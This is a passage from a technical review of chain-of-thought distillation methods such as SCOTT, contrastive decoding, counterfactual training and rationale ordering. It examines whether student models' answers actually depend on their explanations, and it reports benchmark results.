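where both probabilities come from the expert, the maximum runs over all tokens w, and α is 0.1. In the worked step the most probable token has a probability of 0.40, so the threshold is 0.04 and the junk token drops out. The cutoff also protects easy choices. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its contrast is almost zero and many bad continuations would outscore it. With the cutoff, "orn" is the only candidate left. When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

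SCOTT's published code, in the repository *consistent CoT distillation*, has no such cutoff. It computes log P(t | gold) − 0.5 log P(t | perturbed) and takes the maximum over the whole vocabulary. This is half the score given above, so it ranks tokens in the same order. The missing cutoff matters less here than it would in Li and colleagues' method, because SCOTT's score counts the gold log-probability twice. A token with gold probability p reaches a score of zero only if its probability is 1/p times as high with the gold answer as with the perturbed one. That factor is 100 for the junk token in the table and about 330 million for "NetMessage", whose actual ratio is about 37,500. Human raters judged 97 percent of SCOTT's contrastive rationales grammatical, against 99 percent of the greedy ones, so little junk seems to have got through.

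This protection depends on the logarithm. The version of the SCOTT paper hosted by Amazon gives the score as P(t | gold) + G(t), where the first term is a probability rather than a log-probability. With the numbers in the table, that formula would give the junk token the higher score, 4.62 to 1.86. The code uses log-probabilities throughout, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

The code also stops generating as soon as the most probable token in the gold run is the one that starts a new question, so the contrast cannot prolong a rationale that the teacher would otherwise have finished.

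### What the score adds up to

Bayes' rule shows what kind of text this procedure favours. Suppose that a′ is the empty string and that the second run behaves like a teacher that sees only the question. Adding up G over a whole rationale r gives

Σ G(tᵢ) = log P(r | q, a) − log P(r | q)

because the token probabilities in each run multiply to the probability of the whole text. If the model's probabilities are coherent, Bayes' rule gives

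P(r | q, a) = P(r | q) · P(a | q, r) / P(a | q)

and therefore

Σ G(tᵢ) = log [ P(a | q, r) / P(a | q) ]

The sum measures how much the rationale raises the probability of the gold answer. If the teacher assigns "no" a probability of 0.5 from the question alone and 0.9 with the rationale, the sum is log 1.8, or 0.59. In this example, the maximum is log 2, or 0.69, which occurs when the rationale makes the answer certain. A good argument can come close to that maximum, but the bare sentence "the answer is no" can reach it too. Contrastive decoding therefore rewards text that reveals the answer, even if the text only states the answer without giving reasons.

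The combined score includes the ordinary log-probability as well. Over a whole rationale, it comes to

log P(r | q) + 2 log [ P(a | q, r) / P(a | q) ]

Ordinary generation with the answer shown has the same form, but with a 1 in place of the 2. SCOTT therefore doubles the weight on recovering the answer, relative to how likely the teacher would be to write the rationale without seeing the answer.

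With a wrong answer as contrast, the sum of G becomes the change in the log-odds of the gold answer against that wrong one:

Σ G(tᵢ) = log [ P(a | q, r) / P(a′ | q, r) ] − log [ P(a | q) / P(a′ | q) ]

The sum has no upper limit when the contrast is a wrong answer. On a yes/no question, raising the gold answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the sum with this contrast, but only 0.10 with an empty string. The empty string therefore loses most of its effect once the text has made the answer fairly clear, while the wrong answer still has a large one. This may be why the wrong-answer version performed better. On a five-choice question, though, it separates the gold answer from only one of the four alternatives.

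The derivation requires the model's probabilities for text given an answer, and for an answer given text, to fit a single joint distribution. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026), which uses the same identity to train reasoning models, calls this assumption posterior compatibility. Language models satisfy it only roughly. If a coherent teacher gave "no" a probability of one half, the gold answer could at most double a token's probability compared with the empty string. The fivefold increase for "manual" and the hundredfold increase for the junk token would both be impossible. SCOTT's empty-string prompt also contains slightly more than the question, because the code leaves in the unfinished sentence "The answer is ." The identity therefore gives the direction of the score's effect on the text, but not its exact size.

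#### The same quantity as a fault

Recent work treats nearly the same quantity as something to reduce. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, define "probabilistic anchoring" as the share of the model's initial uncertainty about the answer that the rationale removes:

[ log P(a | q, r) − log P(a | q) ] / ( −log P(a | q) )

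The score is limited to between 0 and 1. For a coherent model, the numerator is the sum of G and the denominator is the maximum of that sum, so a rationale that raises the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.85. SCOTT is designed to make this score large. Peng and colleagues want to lower it because a student has to write its rationale without the answer, and they take a rationale that contains a lot of information about the answer as a sign that the student could not have written it.

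They accept that valid reasoning should also make its conclusion more predictable, and worry only about disproportionately high scores. Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Their answers are complete replies to chatbot queries, and a rationale that makes a whole reply easy to predict has probably copied much of it. SCOTT's answers are a single word or option, which any good argument should make easy to predict. But the concern about the student applies to both kinds of task.

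### Results with GPT-NeoX

Wang and colleagues tested the method on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, CREAK (true-or-false claims about named entities) and QASC (eight-choice questions that require combining facts). The scores show how many points of accuracy the simulator gained from each kind of rationale.

| Dataset | Human-written | Greedy | Contrast with empty string | Contrast with wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
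| CommonsenseQA | 16.5 | 12.4 | 18.7 | 21.1 |
| StrategyQA | 15.2 | 26.0 | 29.9 | 33.0 |
| CREAK | 15.7 | 18.3 | 19.4 | 21.9 |
| QASC | 45.6 | 39.8 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

Contrastive decoding with a wrong answer gave the best score on every dataset, 3.6 to 12.3 points above greedy decoding. Greedy rationales scored lower than human ones on CommonsenseQA and QASC but higher on the other two datasets, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that greedy rationales are less consistent than human ones holds only for the first two.

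The measure is called LAS (leakage-adjusted simulatability), but the formula given is the plain difference in accuracy, with no adjustment for leaked answers, so the scores are weak evidence that the reasoning improved. Contrastive decoding selects text from which the teacher can recover the answer. This almost guarantees a better score from the simulator, and the gain could come from clearer restatements of the answer as easily as from better reasons.

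The StrategyQA scores give some reason for suspicion. Greedy rationales scored almost 11 points higher than human ones there, although raters judged that fewer than half of the greedy ones supported the answer. This is probably because the human rationales in StrategyQA only state facts, whereas the teacher tends to end by stating the conclusion. All six greedy rationales that Wang and colleagues print end this way, as do most of the contrastive ones.

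The human ratings are more informative. The annotators who rated the greedy rationales for StrategyQA also rated 100 from each contrastive version, and the table shows the share that met each standard.

| Decoding | Grammatical | New information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrast with empty string | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

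Contrastive decoding raised the share of rationales with new information by 17 points. That share should not have risen if the method worked mainly by leaking the answer, because a restated answer adds no information to the question and its answer. So at least some of the improvement seems to be real. Its size is uncertain, because with samples of 100 the margin of error on the difference in support is about 14 points. The 15-point gain from contrasting with a wrong answer is just outside that margin, and the 10-point gain from contrasting with an empty string is inside it. The annotators' limited agreement adds to the uncertainty. Even with the better method, 37 percent of the rationales did not support their answers.

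Individual examples show both the improvement and its limits. On the Sam Harris question, both contrastive versions replaced the false claim that he is a Hindu with the statement that he is an atheist, which is true and explains the answer. Another question is whether a dozen pickles are good for easing hypertension, and the gold answer is "no". The greedy rationale is about calories. The wrong-answer version is about sodium, which is the right topic, but it gives a recommended daily intake of 2,400 milligrams and puts the sodium in a dozen pickles at about half a gram. That is roughly a fifth of the recommended intake, which if anything supports "yes". Wang and colleagues nevertheless list this example among those where raters scored contrastive decoding above greedy decoding.

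### Costs and wrong labels

Contrastive decoding requires a second forward pass through the teacher for every token, which roughly doubles the computation for writing rationales, but only once, when the dataset is built. The method also requires the teacher's probability for every candidate token, which is a bigger restriction because it rules out teachers available only through a service that returns text. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-NeoX because they could run it themselves. They tested no other teacher, so their results don't show how much the method would help a stronger model. A stronger model probably has less room for improvement, since GPT-4's rationales on StrategyQA were seldom vacuous.

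The method could also make labelling errors worse. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, use almost the same formula to make a model pay more attention to a document in its prompt. Their version, context-aware decoding, has an adjustable weight α. With c for the document, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every token, the score is

(1 + α) log P(t | c, q, t₍<i₎) − α log P(t | q, t₍<i₎)

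If c is the gold answer and α is 1, this is SCOTT's score with the empty string. Shi and colleagues found that an α of 0.5 worked well in general, but used 1 for documents that contradict what the model learned in training. One of their tests replaces the true answer in a document with a random name and counts the model as correct if it gives that name. LLaMA-30B did so on 9.6 percent of questions with ordinary decoding and on 37.7 percent with contrastive decoding.

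That behaviour is desirable when the document is reliable. A teacher prompted with a wrong gold label is in much the same position as a model given the altered document, so contrastive decoding would probably make it justify the wrong label more often. SCOTT relies on this effect when it presents a wrong answer to the teacher as correct, to produce counterfactual rationales for training the student.

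### Later versions of the contrast

A model can also learn to make its explanations depend on the answer. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) describes an additional loss for training a model that explains labels. With the label hidden, the loss pushes the model toward maximum uncertainty about every token of the explanation, so that it cannot write a confident explanation from the input alone. A variant with a wrong label instead of a hidden one gave similar results. This loss has the same weakness as SCOTT, because an explanation that merely repeats the label also depends on it.

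More recent methods apply contrasts to other parts of the process. *DoubtLess* (2026) uses a contrast to shorten a large model's reasoning. It runs a second model under two instructions, one to be brief and one to be verbose, and uses the difference between the two sets of scores to shift the large model's choice of each token. Unlike SCOTT, it restricts the choice to tokens that are already plausible under the large model. It also leaves the large model's scores for ending its reasoning unchanged.

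The sum of log ratios has also become a training signal. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) derives the same sum, with a verified solution in place of the short answer, and uses it to assign credit to individual tokens. In *Purified OPSD* (2026), the teacher sees both the question and a reference solution, and the method subtracts the predictions of a run that sees only the reference. This leaves the question's contribution, which the method adds to the predictions of a model that has seen the question without the reference. SCOTT filters out text that the teacher would write without the answer, whereas *Purified OPSD* filters out text that the teacher could write from the reference alone. The aim of *Purified OPSD* fits the student's situation better, because the student has the question but no reference at test time.

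*Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reverses the roles of answer and rationale. The model writes its rationale normally, and the contrast applies only to the answer, favouring tokens that are more probable with the rationale than without it. To test whether this makes answers depend on the rationale, Yamaguchi gave Qwen3-8B rationales from unrelated GSM8K problems. Under ordinary decoding the model still got 43.4 percent of the answers right, so its answers often did not depend on the rationale. With the contrast, accuracy fell to 27.8 percent.

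When the model used its own rationales, contrastive decoding raised accuracy from 89.2 to 89.9 percent on GSM8K and from 17.2 to 27.6 percent on MATH, a harder set of problems. Annotation of all 1,319 GSM8K rationales shows that the small gain there came from correct rationales. Of the 1,201 correct rationales, 33 had led to a wrong answer under ordinary decoding, and contrastive decoding corrected 10 of these without making any right answers wrong. Among the 118 incorrect rationales, it corrected no wrong answers.

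## Making the student's answer depend on its explanation

Contrastive decoding changes what the teacher writes, but a student trained on better rationales can still answer without using them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The question describes a desk with a fuchsia dog leash and a teal necklace, and asks whether the leash is turquoise. A student trained in the ordinary way wrote that the leash was fuchsia, then answered yes.

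### How a student comes to ignore its rationale

When the rationale comes before the answer, the training loss splits into two parts:

−log P(r, a | q) = −log P(r | q) − log P(a | q, r)

The first part of the loss trains the student to write the rationale, and the second trains it to give the answer that follows. When it predicts the answer, the student sees both the question and the rationale, and the loss does not reward using one over the other. If the question alone makes the gold answer almost certain, the second part is close to zero whatever the rationale contains, so training no longer pushes the student to use the rationale. The answer also supplies few of the terms in the loss, less than 3 percent when a one-token answer follows a 36-token rationale.

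Many questions give away their answers. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of someone who brings a swimsuit to a ski resort. A model can find the correct option, "To swim in a heated pool", by matching "swim" with "swimsuit". Dai and colleagues suggest that a student forms a "preset answer" as soon as it has read the question, and that this also narrows what it writes next.

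A rationale can predict the answer perfectly without influencing it, because both may follow from the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes sufficiency (the rationale determines the answer) from necessity (the model uses the rationale to reach the answer). Simulatability measures something close to sufficiency. Testing necessity requires an intervention, such as changing the rationale while keeping the question the same.

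Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, turn this into two measurements. Let q′ be an altered question and r′ the rationale that belongs to it:

Indirect effect = Acc(q, r) − Acc(q, r′)

Direct effect = Acc(q, r) − Acc(q′, r)

One of their questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The altered question replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and its rationale is that Poseidon and Neptune are both gods of the sea. A model that relies on its rationale should change its answer about Vulcan when given the rationale about Neptune. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30 percent of the time when given altered rationales. This may not be a fault, since a careful reader would also notice that the rationale is about the wrong god.

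The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models depend less on their rationales. On GSM8K, the indirect effect was 56.3 points for ChatGPT and 21.0 for GPT-4. On StrategyQA, the order was reversed, with 15.3 points for ChatGPT and 40.0 for GPT-4.

Recent studies also show that distilled students do not always ignore their chains of thought. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), distilled reasoning models changed their initial answer after writing a chain of thought in 65 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for full reasoning models. The distilled models were also much less certain at the start. This fits the account above, because a student that can't answer from the question alone has more use for its chain of thought. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of distillation on medical questions, cut each chain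 of thought after every step and measured how probable the student's eventual answer was at that point. If the student had chosen its answer before reasoning, the probability would have been high throughout, but the results ruled out this simple version of rationalization.

A test by Dai and colleagues also indicates that the preset answer has less influence than their theory suggests. They compared the student's immediate answer with the one it gave after writing a rationale. On AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions, the ordinary student's final answer was right 30.6 percent of the time when its immediate answer had been right, and 17.8 percent when it had been wrong. That gap could arise without any preset answer, simply because some questions are easier than others. After writing its rationale, the student also replaced a right immediate answer with a wrong one about seven times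 out of ten. The shortcut is therefore most plausible on questions that resemble the training data, where the student has learned which answers tend to go with which questions.

### Before the answer, after it, or as a separate task

A model writes from left to right, so if the training text teaches the student to give its answer before its rationale, the rationale it writes cannot affect that answer.

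| Format | What the student learns to write | Can its rationale affect its answer at test time? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale first | Rationale, then answer | Yes, but it need not |
| Answer first | Answer, then rationale | No |
| Separate tasks | One or the other, depending on a prefix | No |

Hsieh and colleagues use the third format. Each question appears with the prefix "label", for which the target is the answer, and with the prefix "rationale", for which the target is the explanation. The student minimises

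L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

where λ sets the weight of the explanations. At test time only the label prefix is necessary, so the student can answer without the cost of writing a rationale. The table compares this with two alternatives, using T5-base as the student and rationales from PaLM 540B, which had not seen the gold answers. ANLI is a difficult set of natural language inference problems, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems.

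| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale first | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Separate tasks gave the best accuracy on every dataset, though the advantage was large only on ANLI. On two of the four datasets, putting the rationale first was no better than leaving it out.

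However, a student trained this way produces explanations that have little to do with its answers. The two outputs are connected only through the student's weights. Dai and colleagues measured how much a student's explanation helped ChatGPT and GPT-4 predict the student's answer. The gains were 40.8 points for ChatGPT and 29.8 for GPT-4 when the student wrote its explanation first, but only 6.6 and −0.1 points when it was trained to explain and answer as separate tasks.

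*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) found a similar trade-off between the other two formats, using T5-base students trained on GPT-NeoX rationales placed either before or after the answer. On all four datasets, the answer-first student was more accurate, by 1.2 to 4.4 points, but its rationales were less useful for predicting its answers. Neither student was as accurate as one trained on answers alone.

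### Rationales after the label

If a rationale improves accuracy even when it cannot influence the answer, its benefit must come from training. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, investigated which part of the text provides this benefit. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote rationales for CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and QuaRel, a set of two-choice questions about physical comparisons. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. Averaged over the three students, accuracy was as follows.

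| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then label | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Label, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Label, then 15 key tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to it | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

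Every student did better on every dataset when the rationale came after the label rather than before it. Word order hardly mattered in that position, where shuffling the words lowered scores by at most 3 points in any of the nine comparisons. The 15 key tokens did at least as well as full rationales, which averaged 36 tokens. They were selected by applying integrated gradients, the attribution method that RORA also uses, to a GPT-2 that wrote rationales before labels.

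The words have to connect the question with the answer. Words chosen only for their Word2Vec similarity to the label gave no benefit. For QuaRel, Wadhwa and colleagues also paid people to pick the important words in each rationale. Accuracy with these words averaged 73.4 percent, better than with the label alone but worse than with the automatically selected words. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster, the automatically selected tokens include "strength", "throw" and "faster". A student trained to produce such words after its answer probably learns to associate strength with throwing, which can help it choose an answer even though it never writes an argument.

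Measurements inside GPT-2 support this explanation. Wadhwa and colleagues estimated the model's prediction at each layer, using questions that all versions answered correctly. In 80 percent of cases, the right label had a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards with rationales after the label, from layer 39 with rationales before it, and from layer 44 with no rationales. Extra computation is a less likely explanation. When they put meaningless filler tokens before the label, accuracy rose at first, then declined, and never matched its level with real rationales.

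The collapse with shuffled rationales before the label may only show that the students failed to produce usable output, not that coherent reasoning matters there. These students averaged 33 percent on QuaRel, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. When Wadhwa and colleagues masked many of the words instead, the students often wrote mask tokens until they reached the length limit.

#### The teacher saw the label

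The teacher's prompt in this experiment contained the gold answer and asked why "the selected choice answers the question". Its worked examples all begin with a phrase such as "The answer is A because", and the teacher's printed rationales follow the same pattern. So even a student in the rationale-first condition learned to name the answer in its fourth word, before giving any reason. It then had to write the rest of the explanation and repeat the label correctly at the end. The experiment therefore compares two ways of stating the answer early, and it cannot show whether reasoning before an answer would have helped. The prompts also contain a flawed OpenbookQA example, which, as printed, pairs a question about food in a cow's stomach with the answer "suitcase" and a justification about digestive enzymes.

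The order of answer and explanation also matters for a reason specific to rationales written with the answer in view. An answer-first student learns the teacher's distribution, P(r|q,a), because it has already given the answer when it starts explaining. It never has to write these rationales from the question alone, but its rationale cannot guide its answer.

This tradeoff may be worthwhile for a commonsense question with a few options. It is less attractive when the student has to work out the answer step by step. Lee and colleagues found that rationales stating the known answer early account for most of the loss of accuracy in mathematics.

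### Training on arguments for wrong answers

SCOTT keeps the rationale before the answer and adds training examples that the question alone cannot solve. Wang and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning. For each training question, the procedure is:

1. Choose a wrong answer a′, in the same way as for contrastive decoding.
2. Present a′ to the teacher as correct. Using contrastive decoding, the teacher writes a counterfactual rationale r′ in support of it.
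3. Give the student the question with the tag "Counterfactual", and place r′ in its output as if the student had just written it.
4. Train the student to continue with a′. The loss covers only the tokens of that answer:

L_counterfactual = −Σ log P(tᵢ | q, r′, t₍<i₎)

5. Add the ordinary loss on the gold answer and its rationale. These examples carry the tag "Factual", and here the loss covers every token.

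In the strawberry example, the factual half trains the student to produce the teacher's rationale that manual labour can cause back pain, followed by "no". For the counterfactual half, in an invented example, the teacher writes that picking strawberries is gentle exercise, which relieves back pain, so someone with back pain would enjoy it. The student receives that text and must output "yes". Because the loss covers only "yes", it does not train the student to write that picking strawberries relieves back pain.

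The benefit is easiest to see in the loss. A student that ignores both the rationale and the tag gives "no" the same probability p in both halves, so its total loss on the answers is −log p − log(1 − p). With p at 0.99, which would be excellent in ordinary training, the total is 4.62. Its lowest possible total is 1.39, at p = 0.5. A student that follows the rationale with probability 0.95 in each half has a total loss of only 0.10.

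#### What SCOTT's students did

Wang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter students (T5-3B) on the four datasets they had used to compare decoding methods. They measured faithfulness by simulatability, using the student's own answer instead of the gold one. Students trained on contrastive rationales generally scored higher than those trained on greedy or human-written ones, and adding the counterfactual loss raised scores further. However, a higher score does not establish that the student used its rationale.

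In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues replaced half the tokens in each student's rationale with random ones and let the student answer from the damaged text. A student trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so it had largely been answering from the question. Accuracy dropped more for students trained on contrastive rationales than for those trained on greedy ones, and counterfactual training made the drop larger still. The pattern was similar on CREAK.

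They also replaced the students' own rationales with improved ones, which the teacher wrote with the gold answer in view. Accuracy rose most for the students with contrastive and counterfactual training. This comparison is harder to interpret because each student received rationales from the same kind of source as its training data. Contrastive rationales make the answer easier to recover, so some of the gain could come from clearer text rather than from a more faithful student.

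All the distilled students had similar accuracy, though the one trained on human rationales did slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that it did so by exploiting shortcuts between question and answer. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, presumably because they could answer more questions without the explanation. Counterfactual training improved faithfulness at every size tested, but the trend is still a concern because current pipelines often use larger students than these.

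#### Tests by rival teams

The finding that accuracy does not suffer has held up poorly. Dai and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with SCOTT as one of the baselines, and tested it on that and four other benchmarks. Average accuracy was 48.2 percent after training on answers alone, 41.8 with ordinary rationales and 30.8 with SCOTT. SCOTT did not improve faithfulness either, scoring 32.8 points against 35.3 for ordinary distillation. Xie and colleagues also found SCOTT much less accurate with Mistral-7B as the student, averaging 37.0 percent against 53.6 for ordinary distillation.

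Both teams were promoting competing methods, and researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. Both used ChatGPT as the teacher through a service that returns only text, so they probably could not apply contrastive decoding. If so, their results are evidence about the counterfactual data more than about SCOTT as a whole. The deficit is still large enough to doubt that the objective can be added to any pipeline without hurting performance.

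### Agreement without truth

The counterfactual objective rewards an answer that agrees with the rationale, whether or not the rationale is true. At test time the student writes its own rationale, so a perfectly faithful student can only be as accurate as its rationales. If a student writes a rationale supporting the correct answer on 55 percent of questions, but could answer 62 percent correctly from the question alone, making it follow its rationales would lower its accuracy by 7 percentage points.

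Dai and colleagues' students may have been in this position, since training on answers alone worked much better than training on rationales. But that cannot fully explain SCOTT's low score, because SCOTT did not make those students more faithful.

A good reason to accept some loss of accuracy is that, if the answer follows from the rationale, a person can find a mistake by reading the rationale and change the answer by correcting it. When a student writes a false rationale but gives the right answer, the reader cannot tell what produced that answer. But the same training also teaches the student to accept false premises. A student that does not conclude that strawberry picking suits a bad back may be showing better judgment than one that follows the argument, yet the objective counts its answer as an error.

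#### Reading the rationale, the conclusion or the tag

The training does not even guarantee that the student follows the argument. A counterfactual rationale often ends by stating its conclusion, as the invented one does with "would enjoy", so the student can copy the answer from there. The student can also ignore the rationale and rely on the tag. In SCOTT's training data, "Counterfactual" always means that the target is wrong, so on a yes/no question the student can work out the gold answer from the question and reverse it when it sees that tag.

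For each strategy, the table gives the lowest achievable loss on the answer, assuming the student can always identify the gold answer from the question.

| Strategy | Factual | Counterfactual, two options | Counterfactual, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rationale and the tag | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Ignore the rationale, use the tag | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Copy the stated conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
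| Follow the argument | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tag makes the rationale unnecessary when a question has two options, but when there are five, it rules out only the gold answer, and the student needs the rationale to choose among the other four. The objective should therefore work better on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, than on StrategyQA or CREAK, which have two. Students still became more sensitive to damaged rationales on CREAK, so they cannot all have relied on the tag alone. But the tag may be the only useful clue when a counterfactual rationale fails to support its answer. This could be common, since even the best contrastive rationales frequently failed to support correct StrategyQA answers, and false answers are usually harder to defend.

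The tags could also confine the student's reliance on its rationale to the counterfactual mode. In factual training, the question and the rationale always point to the same answer, so the loss never penalises a student for ignoring the rationale. Any reliance on it in factual mode has to carry over from the counterfactual examples through the shared weights, and the damaged-rationale test suggests that some does. Wang and colleagues did not train a student without tags, so the size of the tags' effect is unknown. A simple check would be to give a student a counterfactual rationale under the factual tag and count how often its answer changes.

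Wang and colleagues added the tags to avoid confusing the student about its task. The tags may not be necessary, because the counterfactual loss already excludes the rationale's tokens and so does not train the student to write false arguments. *Making Reasoning Matter* instead uses one model to write rationales and another to answer from them. Paul and colleagues train the second model with the same counterfactual loss, and their formula has no tag. They add a ranking loss meant to make the gold answer score higher with the correct rationale than with the counterfactual one. (The printed version has the sign reversed, probably by mistake.) Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points and robustness to altered rationales by 4.5. These gains come from the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of removing the tags.

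### Other ways to connect answer and rationale

Masked label regularization, the loss from *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, makes the rationale depend on the answer instead. The test was to change the label and check whether the explanation changed too. With the added loss, the share of items with a different explanation for every possible label rose from 78.4 to 88.7 percent. A different explanation is not necessarily a better one, though, and average simulatability rose only from 7.62 to 7.88 points. On e-SNLI it fell from 6.01 to 4.54. The method may help with consistency, but it cannot make the answer faithful to the explanation, because the student writes the answer first.

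PINTO, which came before SCOTT and shares two of its researchers, trains a model to be less confident when its rationale is missing or damaged. GPT-NeoX writes a rationale for every answer option without seeing which is correct, and a smaller model scores each option with its own rationale in view. During training, the method sometimes hides the rationales or replaces 30 percent of their tokens, and then softens the target:

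Q′ = (1 − ε) · Q + ε · U

where Q puts all the probability on the gold answer, U spreads it evenly, and ε sets the mixture. With five options and ε at 0.5, the target for the gold answer drops from 1 to 0.6, and each wrong option gets 0.1. The model still has to find the correct answer among competing arguments, so PINTO does not train it to accept a false one. On CommonsenseQA, this regularization raised accuracy from 59.5 to 61.7 percent and the simulator's score from 18.8 to 24.2. When Wang and colleagues substituted rationales written for a different question, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 without the regularization. That leaves it at about 59 percent, nearly the same as a model with no rationales at all (58.7). The model had learned to use its rationales, but they contributed only a few points. PINTO also needs the 20-billion-parameter model at test time, which defeats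 much of the purpose of distillation.

Xie and colleagues' method, CoPeD, uses bad rationales as material for correction. In one task the student writes a correct rationale, the sentence "the rationale is right", and the answer. In the other it receives the question and an erroneous rationale marked "the rationale is wrong", and must produce a correct one. Unlike SCOTT, CoPeD never asks for a wrong answer. It also gives each example a weight based on its rationale loss Lᵣ and answer loss Lₐ:

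w ∝ exp( −(Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|) / τ )

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. The sum in the brackets equals twice the larger of the two losses, so an example counts for less when either its rationale or its answer is hard to predict. Xie and colleagues intend this to favour rationales that support their answers. However, the answer loss is also low when the question gives the answer away, and a vacuous rationale is easy to predict, so the weighting may favour some of the examples that encourage shortcuts.

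With LLaMA2-7B as the student, CoPeD's average accuracy was 52.9 percent, against 44.3 for ordinary distillation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 judged that the student's rationale supported its own answer in 81.2 percent of cases, up from 74.2. They also judged that it supported the gold answer in 70.2 percent, up from 59.3, which suggests that the rationales themselves had improved.

The student still could not detect errors in its own rationales. Letting it flag and revise them before answering made no significant difference to accuracy. When Xie and colleagues identified the rationales that had led to wrong answers, the student's revisions corrected 15 to 30 percent of those answers. Better reasoning may explain little of this, since random guessing on a four-option question is right 25 percent of the time.

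## What students lose when their training explanations were written toward the answer

A student that reasons before it answers relies on the kind of reasoning it was trained to write. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues tested whether a correctness filter is enough to keep harmful reasoning out of the training text. They compared two sets of reasoning chains that had passed the same filter, one that the teacher wrote from the questions alone and one that it wrote with the gold answers in its prompt.

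### Two training sets with one difference

The teacher was Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. For each mathematics problem, it wrote two chains of thought from the question alone and two from a prompt that added the gold answer and asked for the reasoning that reaches it. Lee and colleagues compared the final answers with the gold ones, using a checker that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and kept the first correct chain of each kind. They kept only the problems that had a correct chain of both kinds, which left 935 problems, each with a matched pair.

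The students were also copies of Qwen3-8B. One trained on the blind chains and another on the answer-shown chains, and both received only the question as input. Each made a single pass through its training data in batches of 48, which took about 20 updates. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and the table gives the average scores.

| Test | Blind chains | Answer-shown chains | Loss |
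|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university-level problems) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |

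Training on the blind chains did not lower the model's MATH-500 score from its original 95.2, as expected, since the student was learning to imitate itself. Training on the answer-shown chains raised its share of wrong answers from about 5 to 21 percent. In one pair of runs, the blind-trained student solved 86 problems that the answer-shown student missed, and missed only 8 that the answer-shown student solved.

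The loss was larger on harder problems. The blind-trained student scored about 95 on both GSM8K and MATH-500, but the loss on MATH-500 was more than three times the loss on GSM8K, and it reached 20.1 points on the two hardest levels of MATH-500. The AIME loss was measured on only 60 problems and amounts to about 16 of them, but it was at least 26.7 points with every seed.

For the programming benchmarks, the teacher saw a reference program instead of a short answer, and the filter kept reasoning chains whose code passed the tests. This left 379 matched pairs. The loss on MBPP+ ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across seeds. The loss on HumanEval+ was only 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

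The harm came from what the answer-shown chains contained, not from their length. These chains were about 5,800 characters shorter than their blind partners, and shorter training text might teach a student to stop thinking too soon. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each blind chain to the length of its partner and retrained. The new student scored 95.0 on MATH-500, practically the same as with full-length chains. On MBPP+, a student trained on cut blind chains scored 70.7 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for one trained on answer-shown chains, even though the cut chains were shorter.

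### Answers before reasons

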